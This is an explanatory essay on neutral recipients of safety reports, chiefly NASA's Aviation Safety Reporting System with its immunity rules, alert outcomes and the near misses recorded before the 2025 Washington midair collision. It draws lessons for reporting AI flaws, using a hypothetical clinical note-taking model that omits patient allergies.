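# Neutral Recipients of Safety Reports in Aviation, Medicine and Software, and Their Lessons for AI

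## Why safety reports may need an outside recipient

A safety reporting system collects accounts of things that went wrong, or nearly did, from the people who saw them, to help prevent a repeat. These accounts usually go first to the company that makes the product or employs the witness. Some industries also let people report to a neutral recipient, a body that neither makes the product nor punishes the people who report. In the United States, a pilot can write to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a doctor or patient to the Food and Drug Administration's MedWatch, and a security researcher to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Channels for AI exist too, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* and judged AI flaw reporting to be decades behind software flaw reporting.

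In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys software that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. One firm sells the software, another trained its language model, and a cloud provider runs the model. In the weeks after an update, a hospital pharmacist finds four draft notes that leave out a drug allergy the patient had mentioned. Doctors catch all four before anyone prescribes. The pharmacist writes to the software firm, whose support desk replies that its own code has not changed and that the wording comes from the model. The model's developer says it cannot reproduce the fault without the instructions the software firm adds to each request, and that the cloud provider may be serving a different version. The cloud provider says it does not read its customers' data and refers the hospital back to the software's seller. Each answer is defensible, but the hospital still does not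 know what caused the fault or who should investigate it. Meanwhile, a clinic in another state has seen the same omission twice and attributed it to a faulty microphone.

In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, Raj Ratwani of the MedStar Health Research Institute describes evaluations that found several errors in each patient encounter, with critical information missing from the draft note or material included that did not belong. In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, published a small survey of 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Of these, 31% had seen AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading, and another 35% could not say whether they had. Nine percent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. According to ECRI, no central system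 in health care tracks how often AI output is wrong or misleading.

### How a warning stops

Fear can stop people from reporting safety problems. Health workers name fear of shame or discipline as a key barrier, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' summary of ECRI's safety concerns for 2026. In his foreword to the World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), WHO patient safety envoy Liam Donaldson writes that if managers use an incident to punish a nurse, other staff hide their mistakes, and the source of the risk remains for the next patient. The speaker in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* says outside researchers worry about breaching a developer's terms of service, losing their accounts (which has happened to people) and losing a future job at the company.

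The maker has reasons to play down a warning. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a report can give the maker a reputation for unsafe products, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that worry about exposing intellectual property leads to under-reporting. But makers also want to know about problems with their products. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 40% paid for valid reports of security flaws. The maker is often the only party able to fix the product, so an outside recipient that kept a warning from it would be worse than having no outside recipient.

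In the same sample, 36% of vendors had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Hallucination, a model's production of false content, came up seven times in the policies, and vendors ruled it out of scope in six of them. The pharmacist's letter would probably fall outside most of these programmes, because a missing allergy does not give an intruder access to a system. Piao and colleagues also observe that an application vendor may not control the model underneath its product, and that the person who finds a problem may be unable to tell whose model it is. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives a vendor in that position two options: redirect the reporter to the firm whose component is at fault, or contact that firm itself. All three of the hospital's suppliers chose to redirect.

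Even when parties are willing to share evidence, each holds only part of it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the signs of an AI incident are scattered across cloud providers, downstream developers and partner companies, and that none of them sees everything. Automated monitoring only partly helps, and Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. In the invented case, the hospital has four bad notes and the clinic has two, and neither number seems large on its own. Aviation had the same problem in 1974, when a TWA flight crashed into a mountain that a United crew had narrowly missed six weeks earlier because of the same misunderstanding with air traffic control. According to Connell (2017) in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*,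 the regulator had heard about the near miss, but no method existed for passing it to other airlines.

Often nobody has a duty to pass the warning on, either. CERT/CC knows of no requirement that someone who finds a software flaw report it to the vendor. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain AI systems to report serious incidents, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the Act defines these mainly by harm that has already occurred. Four allergies that doctors caught in time would not meet that definition.

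### The terms

The software's tendency to drop allergies is a *hazard*, a condition that could cause harm, whether or not it already has. Each of the four notes was a *near miss*, an event that caused no harm but easily could have. An *incident* is an event in which something went wrong, with or without injury, but each law or programme sets its own threshold. WHO counts near misses and hazards as incidents, whereas the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition many AI policies borrow, requires actual harm. The pharmacist has seen four incidents under WHO's definition and none under the OECD's.

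A system that collects reports only after harm occurs misses most of the useful evidence. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a study of hospital reporting, describes two assumptions behind voluntary reporting: many near misses usually precede a major accident and share its causes, and the people present can describe conditions that everyone will soon forget. These assumptions may hold less well for AI, where an update can suddenly create a new fault. Still, they are the best argument for collecting near misses, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI.

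The recipient of a *confidential* report knows who the reporter is and keeps it secret, while the recipient of an *anonymous* report doesn't know. Anonymity protects better against a leak or a court order, but it can leave the recipient unable to ask follow-up questions, such as which version of the software was running. Only three of the twelve systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow anonymous reports. Before anyone else reads a report, confidential systems normally *de-identify* it by removing whatever could reveal who made it or who was involved.

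Reporting can be voluntary or mandatory. Some researchers want mandatory reports of every AI incident and near miss, though this would mean more work for both companies and the authorities that must read the reports. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance from an American hospital accreditor and an AI coalition, prefers that reports be voluntary and go to an independent organisation, arguing that new obligations could stifle innovation. European aviation law uses both kinds of reporting and protects the reporter in each, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites as proof that a duty to report is compatible with not punishing the person who reports.

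Limited immunity and safe harbors are easy to confuse. *Limited immunity* is a regulator's promise to waive penalties, under stated conditions, for someone who reported. A *safe harbor* is a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban someone for good-faith research or reporting, and a company can give one without a change in the law. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) drafts a safe harbor with legal and technical parts. In the legal part, a developer promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research within its published rules. In the technical part, it promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, to hear appeals, and to reinstate those it has wrongly penalised. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours the same coverage but rejects blanket immunity and would require researchers to show that they had met specified conditions.

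Legal protection for outside researchers has grown slowly. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would stop seeking charges against good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking statute, CyberScoop reported. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major model developer that offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws, has since published a standard safe harbor that firms can adopt for AI research. Each safe harbor binds only the company that adopts it, so a researcher who wanted to test the hospital's note-taking software might need one from each of three companies.

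*Triage* means sorting reports by urgency and credibility to decide which get attention first. It has to handle deliberately false reports as well as mistaken ones. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could file false reports to distract regulators from real incidents. A *coordinator* is an intermediary that passes a flaw report to every affected company and arranges when it becomes public. If the pharmacist had found a coordinator, it could have written to all three firms on the same day without naming the hospital.

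### Three meanings of "neutral"

People use "neutral" in three senses when describing a recipient of safety reports. The recipient may have no commercial stake, meaning that it neither sells the product nor competes with the firm that does. It may have no power to punish, so a report to it cannot turn into a fine or a lost licence. Or it may owe no duty to one side, unlike a trade association, which represents its members, or a lawyer for someone who found a software flaw. That lawyer meets the first two conditions, but no vendor would accept the lawyer as neutral.

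The FDA is a regulator, so it fails the test of having no power to punish. This matters more for some reporters than others. A nurse who reports a faulty infusion pump has little to fear from the agency, but the pump's manufacturer has a good deal to fear. The power to punish also gives people a reason to answer a regulator's questions, and a recipient without it may know exactly what is wrong and be unable to make anyone act. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a proposed solution, borrowed from aviation, that would separate reporting from liability and give investigation to an independent authority.

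ECRI nearly meets all three criteria. It is an independent nonprofit with no regulatory powers, and it has taken confidential reports about medical technology since 1972. In August 2026 it explicitly extended the service to AI errors and near misses. Its staff triage and investigate each report, tell the submitter what they found and, if they see a wider risk, alert manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. The pharmacist could have reported to ECRI, but the three firms might still not have changed anything, because ECRI can only make recommendations. It also covers only health care.

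### Learning reports and whistleblowers' complaints

Connell, who directed NASA's programme, described it as a "Reporting System for Learning", not a system for whistleblowing or enforcement. A learning report describes what happened so that others can avoid it. It does not have to identify a culprit, may well concern the reporter's own mistake, and is still mostly useful with the names removed. A whistleblower's complaint seeks to hold an identifiable person or organisation to account for alleged wrongdoing, so it is useless without the names. Someone who admits an error therefore wants immunity from penalties, while a whistleblower wants protection from retaliation by the accused.

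The pharmacist's letter is a learning report. An employee of the software firm who knew that managers had seen the same omissions in testing and hidden them from customers would have a complaint. Writers on the subject confuse the two. Digital Health Insights, summarising the hospital guidance, recommends confidential, blinded reporting as a way to encourage "responsible whistleblowing". This confusion is harmful because staff who suspect that their reports will become evidence against colleagues stop sending them, and an allegation of concealment sent to a learning system may be turned into an anonymous lesson about testing. The same facts can support either kind of report, so a recipient needs a rule, known in advance, for handling reports that turn out to be accusations.

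### Six questions for every case

Reporting systems differ in so many details that comparison needs a fixed set of questions.

1. Who may report? *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists manufacturers, companies, practitioners, users and any affected party as possible reporters, whom different systems either require or merely permit to come forward. A channel open only to developers would never have heard from the pharmacist.

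2. What protects them? The answer might be secrecy, limited immunity, a safe harbor or nothing, and it should match what the likely reporter fears. Immunity from a regulator's fine is no use to a researcher who expects to lose an account.

3. What stays secret? Names are the obvious item, but companies also want to protect trade secrets, and details of an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standardised reports use broad categories in place of free narrative, to protect privacy. That sacrifices the first-hand detail which makes hospital reports worth reading, and no design escapes the trade entirely.

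4. What can the recipient do? It may only file the report, or it may investigate, warn other users, publish over the maker's objection, or order a repair. In January 2025 *Infrastructure for AI Agents* found nothing that committed government or industry to respond to the reports that civil-society AI databases were collecting.

5. Who pays? Money from the makers, or from the agency that regulates them, can bring back the very dependence that an outside recipient is supposed to avoid. A service with no secure funding may close just as people begin to trust it.

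6. How does anyone know it worked? A count of reports cannot settle this, because a rise may mean more danger or more trust. Sidhu and colleagues warn that collecting information does not in itself reduce risk, and medicine has learned as much from experience. Donaldson, writing for WHO, called the record of patient-safety reporting disappointing beside that of aviation. Hospitals' systems had done best at following trends and spotting new clusters of harm, he wrote, and had found it much harder to draw from them, routinely, lessons that anyone could act on.

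## NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects reports of mistakes, near misses and hazards from people who work in American aviation. NASA is close to a neutral recipient because it doesn't build airliners and has no power to fine pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and runs air traffic control, funds the system and waives some penalties for people who report to it. The arrangement grew out of a crash similar to one that another airline's crew had narrowly avoided earlier.

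### The crash and the warning before it

On December 1, 1974, high crosswinds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, diverted to Dulles. About 44 miles out, a controller cleared the crew for an instrument approach without giving them a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet at once. On the way down he noticed a 3,400-foot minimum on his chart but decided it did not apply to his route. The aircraft hit Mount Weather in Virginia, about 25 nautical miles from the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

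The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the crash to a misunderstanding. Pilots assumed that a controller who had them on radar would not clear them for an approach until they were past the high ground. Controllers assumed that a crew cleared this way was responsible for its own height above the terrain. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), another crew had received a similar clearance about half an hour earlier, asked the controller for the minimum altitude and landed safely.

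Six weeks before that, a United Airlines crew had made TWA's mistake at the same place. As FAA's *ASRS* recounts, they were flying at night and discovered only after landing how low they had been. They reported it through a programme United had started in January 1974, which let pilots report safety problems anonymously and promised not to punish them. United's staff contacted the FAA at the Dulles tower and came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and watch flights on radar when they had time. They also went over the chart with several other United pilots, all of whom read it correctly. The airline decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA and sent a reminder to its own crews.

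United's decision was reasonable given what it knew. One crew had misread a chart and several other pilots had not. Only someone who also saw other airlines' reports could have noticed a pattern, and nobody had the job of comparing them.

But a missing channel explains only part of the crash. The US Air Force and TWA itself had already told the FAA that pilots might take the words "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend. The FAA had known about this confusion for several years, and the NTSB counted the FAA's failure to clear it up among the contributing causes. In an interview for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association article *Safety through confidentiality*, Connell, the former ASRS director, recalled the FAA saying that it did not know what to do with United's information. A better channel could have carried United's warning to TWA, but it would not have made the FAA act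 on what it already knew.

### Why the FAA handed its programme to NASA

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said people did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and they asked the FAA for a reporting system with immunity. The FAA opened one in spring 1975 and offered to waive discipline for people who reported promptly, and for others involved in the same event, except in cases of crime, accident, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

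This was generous on paper, but the industry did not trust it. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote around 1995 as director of ASRS, attributes this distrust to misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforces the rules. Connell told AOPA that the programme had received no reports after six months, and that the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the FAA it could not be the recipient if it wanted the system to work. The FAA may have accepted this sooner than she remembered. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the advisory circular that sets out the current terms, dates the programme to April 30, 1975 and the agreement with NASA to August 15, three and a half months later.

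NASA had its own reasons to agree, because researchers at its Ames center in California studied human error and wanted first-hand accounts of it. They had already begun work on an anonymous reporting scheme modelled on a military one. ASRS opened on April 15, 1976, and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, or about 16 a day, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, had also insisted on strong immunity, so the recipient was not the only change. But the FAA had offered immunity in 1975 too, and had received almost no reports.

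### The path of a report

Suppose an airline first officer misreads a clearance and levels off 1,000 feet too low. A controller notices, and nobody is hurt. The first officer files a report that evening.

Pilots, mechanics, flight attendants, drone operators and anyone else who has seen something unsafe can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) online or on a postage-free form. The form asks for a narrative in the reporter's own words, with their name and contact details on a separate identification strip. Airline employees can also report to their company's safety programme, which may forward a copy to ASRS. Connell (2016), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, counted 254 of these company programmes at 110 airlines and other operators.

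ASRS staff first check whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, they must send it, with her name attached, to the FAA and either the Justice Department or the NTSB. Reynard wrote that the staff told the people who filed the reports when this happened. An altitude error without injury or damage is neither a crime nor an accident, so her report goes on to the analysts.

At least two analysts read each report. Most analysts have worked as pilots, air traffic controllers or aircraft mechanics, though young pilots from San Jose State University help with the first screening. If something is unclear, an analyst can phone the reporter, whose name and phone number are on an identification strip on the form. The staff then date-stamp the strip and return it to the reporter as proof that she filed on time. They keep no copy, so the confidential report becomes anonymous and analysts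 can no longer contact her with questions. According to the FAA, no breach of confidentiality has occurred under NASA's management.

The analysts also delete company names, aircraft numbers and anything else that could identify the people involved. They may replace her airport's name with "ZZZ", as they do in many published reports. Then they code the event so that researchers can find it later. In Reynard's time, the codes covered what had contributed to the event and what had kept it from becoming an accident, which in her case was an attentive controller.

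Connell explained that the staff record basic facts for every report, such as the month, location and aircraft type. They fully code all reports of near midair collisions, near collisions with terrain, losses of control and critical problems with equipment or on the ground. Only about 7% of reports reach the public database, which went online in 2006.

When a report suggests an urgent hazard, the analysts write to an organisation that could fix it, such as an FAA office, an airport or a manufacturer. For example, pilots flying over the California desert reported blinding glare from the mirrors of a solar power plant whose construction the FAA had approved, and some strayed from their heading or altitude. ASRS issued an alert, the California Energy Commission heard about the problem, and the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors. By mid-2016 the staff had counted only 12 reports of the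 glare among well over a million on other subjects, too few for any statistical test to pick out, though an experienced reader could.

The first officer's story may also appear, without her name, in CALLBACK, the system's monthly newsletter. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that the newsletter gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. Reynard thought such feedback essential because people who see no result stop writing. In his day, the programme returned the strip with a letter of thanks, two blank forms and the latest CALLBACK, and encouraged analysts to add a short personal note.

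### What the immunity covers

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using a report sent to NASA, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action, unless the information concerns an accident or a crime. The rule sets no filing deadline and applies whether or not the mistake was innocent. But it protects only the report, so if a controller who noticed a pilot's error tells the FAA, the agency can use that evidence to pursue the same event.

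For this situation the FAA also offers a waiver of penalties, in Advisory Circular 00-46F. The agency may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate".
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in an enforcement case during the five years before the event.
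- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when she learned of it or should have.

A pilot who benefits from the waiver still has the finding of violation on her record, so she cannot count on the waiver again for five years. The circular mentions fines and suspensions but not the permanent loss of a certificate. It does not cover air traffic controllers, who have a separate programme. It also states that it is not legally binding, whereas the ban on using reports is a regulation.

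A timely report does not guarantee the waiver. In *Administrator v. Ricotta*, as summarized by the law firm Shackelford, the FAA suspended a pilot's airline transport certificate for 45 days after he strayed from a clearance to climb to and maintain 11,000 feet. He blamed faulty equipment and argued that his report to NASA entitled him to a waiver in any case. A judge found that the instruments had worked and that the pilot had not shown that his error was inadvertent. The NTSB, which hears appeals in such cases, asked the judge to clarify the second finding and then upheld the suspension, noting that the pilot had not explained how he misread two independent altimeters.

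Board member Sumwalt found the case troubling. He believed that the vast majority of professional pilots' altitude deviations are inadvertent, but he concurred because this pilot had kept blaming his equipment and had never tried to prove an honest mistake. This puts pilots in an awkward position, since the best defence against the charge may undermine their claim to the waiver. The law firm's author concluded that the bar for proving inadvertence was fairly high. One case does not show how often the FAA refuses the waiver, but it does make the promise of one less reassuring.

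The FAA narrowed the waiver in July 1979, after a controversy over whether reporters needed immunity from penalties at all. Reynard thought keeping the original version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He also thought a reporting system could conceivably start without a waiver, but not without a ban on using the reports as evidence.

### Scale, staff and money

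By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA says ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although the count for February 2026 was 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of the February reports, and controllers sent 266.

The staff is small for that volume. In 2018 it had 28 full-time and part-time employees, all from the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. Connell told AOPA that funding had been flat since 1997, yet annual intake had doubled from 45,603 reports in 2007 to 91,970 in 2016. Part of that growth probably came from airlines forwarding their own reports electronically.

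By contrast, the number of alerts fell from 342 in 2007 to 115 in the 21 months to September 2017, according to Connell's figures. This might be because there were fewer urgent hazards or because analysts had twice as much to read. Alerts have since become more frequent, with 36 in February 2026 alone.

The FAA pays NASA to run the system, and NASA pays for the director. Connell said this arrangement protects the system's independence. It keeps reporters' names from the regulator, but it also leaves the regulator in charge of most of the budget, even though many of the reports involve the FAA's own air traffic control. There is no evidence that the FAA has used this control to punish the system, but two decades of flat funding would limit any recipient's work, whatever the motive.

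### How often an alert leads to action

ASRS has followed up on its alerts since it began, so their results are unusually easy to check. In the system's first quarter, Billings and colleagues sent 130 alert bulletins and received responses to 108. Recipients were taking action in 70 cases.

Later results are weaker. From 2007 to 2016 the staff issued 2,100 alerts and received 887 responses, which Connell sorted as follows.

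| Response to the alert | Share of 887 responses |
|---|---|
| Took action because of the alert | 21% |
| Had begun to act before the alert arrived | 15% |
| Began to act because of the alert, not yet finished | 12% |
| Agreed with the facts but saw no problem | 7% |
| Was still investigating | 4% |
| Agreed with the facts but could not resolve the issue | 3% |
| Disputed the facts | 21% |
| Had too little information to act | 13% |
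| Had no jurisdiction | 3% |
| Received the alert for information only | 1% |

Connell classed the first six rows, 62% of responses, as positive, but that total includes recipients who saw no problem or could not fix the one reported. Recipients credited the alert with completed action in about 186 responses, or at most 9% of the 2,100 alerts. Adding unfinished action raises the figure to 14%. The true share may be higher, because an organisation can fix a problem without writing back. Two FAA offices receive every alert, yet the agency responded to only 304 of them, about one in seven.

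Even 9% is useful when the fix costs little and the hazard could bring down an airliner. The figures also leave out slower effects, such as changes to rules and training. NASA says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. It also credits ASRS with a key role in the development of crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question each other's decisions. Other people and accidents also influenced these changes, and NASA concedes that nobody can know which accidents the system prevented.

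ASRS cannot order repairs and does not make formal recommendations. One of its founders, the physician Charles Billings, defended this restraint by arguing that any fix raises questions of cost and feasibility, and that a reporting system that takes sides on these will lose its credibility. ASRS therefore depends on other organisations to act on its warnings, and the 2025 midair collision near Washington followed years of recorded near misses.

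### What the reports cannot show

Nobody checks whether a report is true before it enters the database. Reynard explained that analysts may phone the reporter but may not contact anyone else to confirm or refute the account, and that the system also lacks the resources to investigate. In *ASRS Database Online*, NASA tells users that it cannot confirm the details. Honest witnesses also make mistakes. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements. About a fifth of the recipients who answered alerts disputed the facts, though some had an interest in doing so.

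The lack of verification matters less for an alert than it would for a prosecution, since an airport manager who hears that a taxiway sign is confusing can go and look at it. The rule against contacting third parties also protects the reporter, because a call to her airline about the incident might identify her. A recipient that wanted verified facts would have to accept that risk or find another way to check.

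The reports also cannot be used to calculate accident or error rates. Whether someone files depends on whether they have heard of ASRS, how serious the event seemed and what they stand to gain. The number of reports also doesn't show how many flights passed without trouble. The FAA therefore advises against using the data to estimate distributions or trends, but recommends it for spotting hazards that deserve further study.

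Many people file for the immunity. Connell told AOPA that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with infractions, which leaves 58% that might. This probably skews the collection towards events that could lead to the loss of a licence. Reporters still have little reason to lie, because the FAA sees only de-identified narratives from the collection, so a favourable account would not help them in an enforcement case. Reynard found that people admitted human error, usually their own, in more than 70% of reports. Without immunity, the system would probably not receive these accounts.

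The remaining reports often concern hazards for which nobody was legally at fault. In one that Connell described, an Airbus captain saw a cargo smoke warning after parking at the gate. The crew discharged the extinguishing agent and evacuated the aircraft. A routine insecticide treatment that nobody had told them about had triggered the warning. Every airline that sprays its cargo holds could use that information, even though regulators had no need to punish anyone.

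### The pilot survey that NASA withheld

Voluntary reports cannot be used to calculate how often safety problems occur, so NASA tried to measure this with a separate project, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). From 2001 to 2004, interviewers telephoned tens of thousands of pilots and asked how often they had recently experienced events such as near collisions and equipment failures. Because NASA chose which pilots to call, their answers could in principle be used to estimate rates.

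The Associated Press asked for the survey results under the freedom of information law, and NASA refused. A senior official wrote that releasing them could harm public confidence in airlines and their commercial welfare. After the refusal became public in October 2007, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, disowned that reasoning before a House committee. NASA published an edited version of the data on December 31. In 2009 a National Research Council committee criticised the survey's design and advised against using the published data to estimate rates or trends.

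The survey's weaknesses were a reason to publish it with warnings, but they do not excuse NASA's first explanation for withholding it. NASA sold no tickets and could not punish an airline, yet it put the industry's reputation ahead of the public's interest in the findings. It was independent of the FAA, as pilots had wanted in 1975, but not of the airlines. The dispute did not involve ASRS reports, and the official's commercial argument did not concern pilots' names. Even so, the dispute suggests that a neutral recipient needs a publication rule that it cannot set aside when the results are embarrassing.

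### The FAA's order of October 2026

On October 28, 2026 the FAA issued Order 8070.2, which limits public access to certain safety information that companies, unions and other participants voluntarily share through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry that looks for hazards affecting more than one organisation. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) lists safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records among the protected material. The FAA will generally withhold this material from people who file freedom of information requests, and may do so indefinitely. The protection does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse, and the FAA may still publish de-identified or aggregated findings.

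The order leaves ASRS in place. ASRS protects individuals from the regulator by keeping their names from it and waiving some penalties, whereas the order keeps information that organisations give the regulator secret from the public. FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025), the proposal that preceded the order, makes an FAA employee a co-chair of the team and does not waive any fines or suspensions.

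The FAA argues that secrecy is needed because companies will hold back early warnings if competitors, lawyers or reporters can obtain them before anyone has checked the facts. That is plausible, and in 1974 United and the FAA failed to recognise a hazard that affected several airlines. But the order also protects information about whether participants have made the voluntary safety improvements that the team recommends. Outsiders may therefore have to rely on whatever summary the FAA chooses to release to learn whether an airline acted on a warning.

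## Recorded near misses before the 2025 Washington midair collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport for years, sometimes to NASA. Tower controllers had also proposed moving the helicopter route away from where the aircraft later collided.

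A warning can fail because nobody reports the hazard, nobody recognises a pattern in the reports, or nobody acts on the pattern. Each failure needs a different remedy, and protecting reporters mainly helps when too few people report hazards. All three failures occurred in Washington, in different organisations, but the failure to act is the hardest to excuse.

### A helicopter route under a landing path

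The helicopter was flying south on Route 4, which the FAA had charted along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The jet was approaching runway 1, the main runway, when a controller asked its crew to land instead on runway 33, whose approach path crosses Route 4. According to the NTSB's final accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a landing airplane, and the gap would be smaller if the helicopter flew farther out over the water. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

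The FAA had not designed its helicopter routes to keep helicopters apart from airplanes. Controllers relied on helicopter crews to see and avoid landing traffic, and this crew twice told the controller it had the jet in sight. Three pilots from the same Army battalion told investigators they had assumed that staying within the altitude limit kept them clear of airplanes. The controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters that night, although the tower had enough staff to split the job.

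### The close calls on record

The NTSB examined six systems that collect safety reports, and five of them held accounts of close calls near the airport.

| System | Who reports | Period | Close calls | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines' voluntary programmes | Pilots | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | Each airline; ASIAS |
| FAA voluntary programme | Controllers | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | FAA air traffic staff; ASIAS |
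| FAA mandatory reports | Controllers | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA air traffic staff; ASIAS |
| FAA near midair collision database | Pilots and controllers | Jan 1987–Mar 2021 | 30 (any aircraft) | The public |
| NASA's ASRS | Anyone in aviation | 1988–2024 | 33 | The public |
| Army near-miss system | Army personnel | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | The Army |

ASIAS, a programme overseen by the FAA, pools data from airlines, controllers and others for analysis. Two systems may hold reports of the same event, so adding up the rows could count it twice. The NTSB concluded that in the four years before the collision, people had reported more than 18 close calls a year between airplanes and helicopters.

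NASA's 33 reports average less than one a year, but they describe much of what went wrong in the 2025 collision. Pilots wrote that controllers had not told them about a helicopter nearby. Controllers wrote that handling airplanes and helicopters at once was difficult, and a tower supervisor reported a helicopter at 800 feet where the limit was 200. In April 2024 an airline pilot reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that no controller had mentioned, and asked for better separation between landing airplanes and helicopters over the river.

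The closest precedent came in 2013, when a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in what an NTSB investigator called "the very same location", according to FlightGlobal. One of the jet's pilots reported to NASA that the helicopter seemed to turn directly into their path and that the captain turned hard right to avoid it.

Radar and other tracking data contained many more encounters. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times. That number probably exaggerates the danger, because it includes encounters in which the helicopter crew could see the airplane and was keeping clear of it. In 85 of the encounters, however, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. A separate analysis of 523 helicopter flights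 on the northern part of Route 4 over 13 months found that 260 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Before the collision, nobody routinely tracked close encounters or flights above the altitude limit.

### Why so few people saw a pattern

Military flights made up 79% of the helicopter traffic on the routes near the airport, yet the Army's reporting system contained no reports of near misses there. In the year before the collision, the battalion's near-miss reports covered three wildlife strikes, an event on the ground and an off-duty event. None of the pilots the NTSB interviewed had ever filed a near-miss report. The system accepted anonymous reports but did not offer immunity from punishment.

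This silence may have been due more to a lack of information than to fear. A helicopter crew may never learn that it set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit, and the FAA had no established process for telling the crew. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had set off such alarms.

Some events in the tower probably went unreported too. A former quality-control specialist, who worked there from 2018 to January 2022, told the NTSB that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". She also said she had faced retaliation for raising safety problems. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation by the head of the investigation's safety data group, lists fear of retaliation among the findings about the FAA's air traffic management.

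PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had access to its own pilots' reports and some pooled data from other airlines, but not to the radar data on close encounters. Neither PSA nor the pilots' and controllers' unions had identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at the airport, although union representatives sat on the committees that review voluntary reports. Relevant reports were also rare, making up 85 of the 16,116 that airline pilots had filed about the airport.

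The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control towers, had access to most of the data, but its officials acknowledged at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed the signs of risk. Their analyses had not separated helicopters from each airport's other traffic, and Reagan National had not stood out. The airport even looked safer than average on one common measure, with collision-avoidance systems ordering airliners to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But that measure left out the stretch of the approach where the collision happened, because the systems suppress such orders below 900 feet and Route 4 lay far below that.

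FAA software also flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport over three years. The staff who reviewed them looked mainly for broken rules and classified none as a near midair collision.

### What local staff asked for

Under FAA rules, the tower's manager could propose changes to the helicopter routes, working with a task force of local pilots, police, military and FAA staff. Only a more senior FAA official, the Terminal Operations Service Area Director, could approve them. That director was supposed to review the route chart every year, but the FAA could not give the NTSB a record of any such review.

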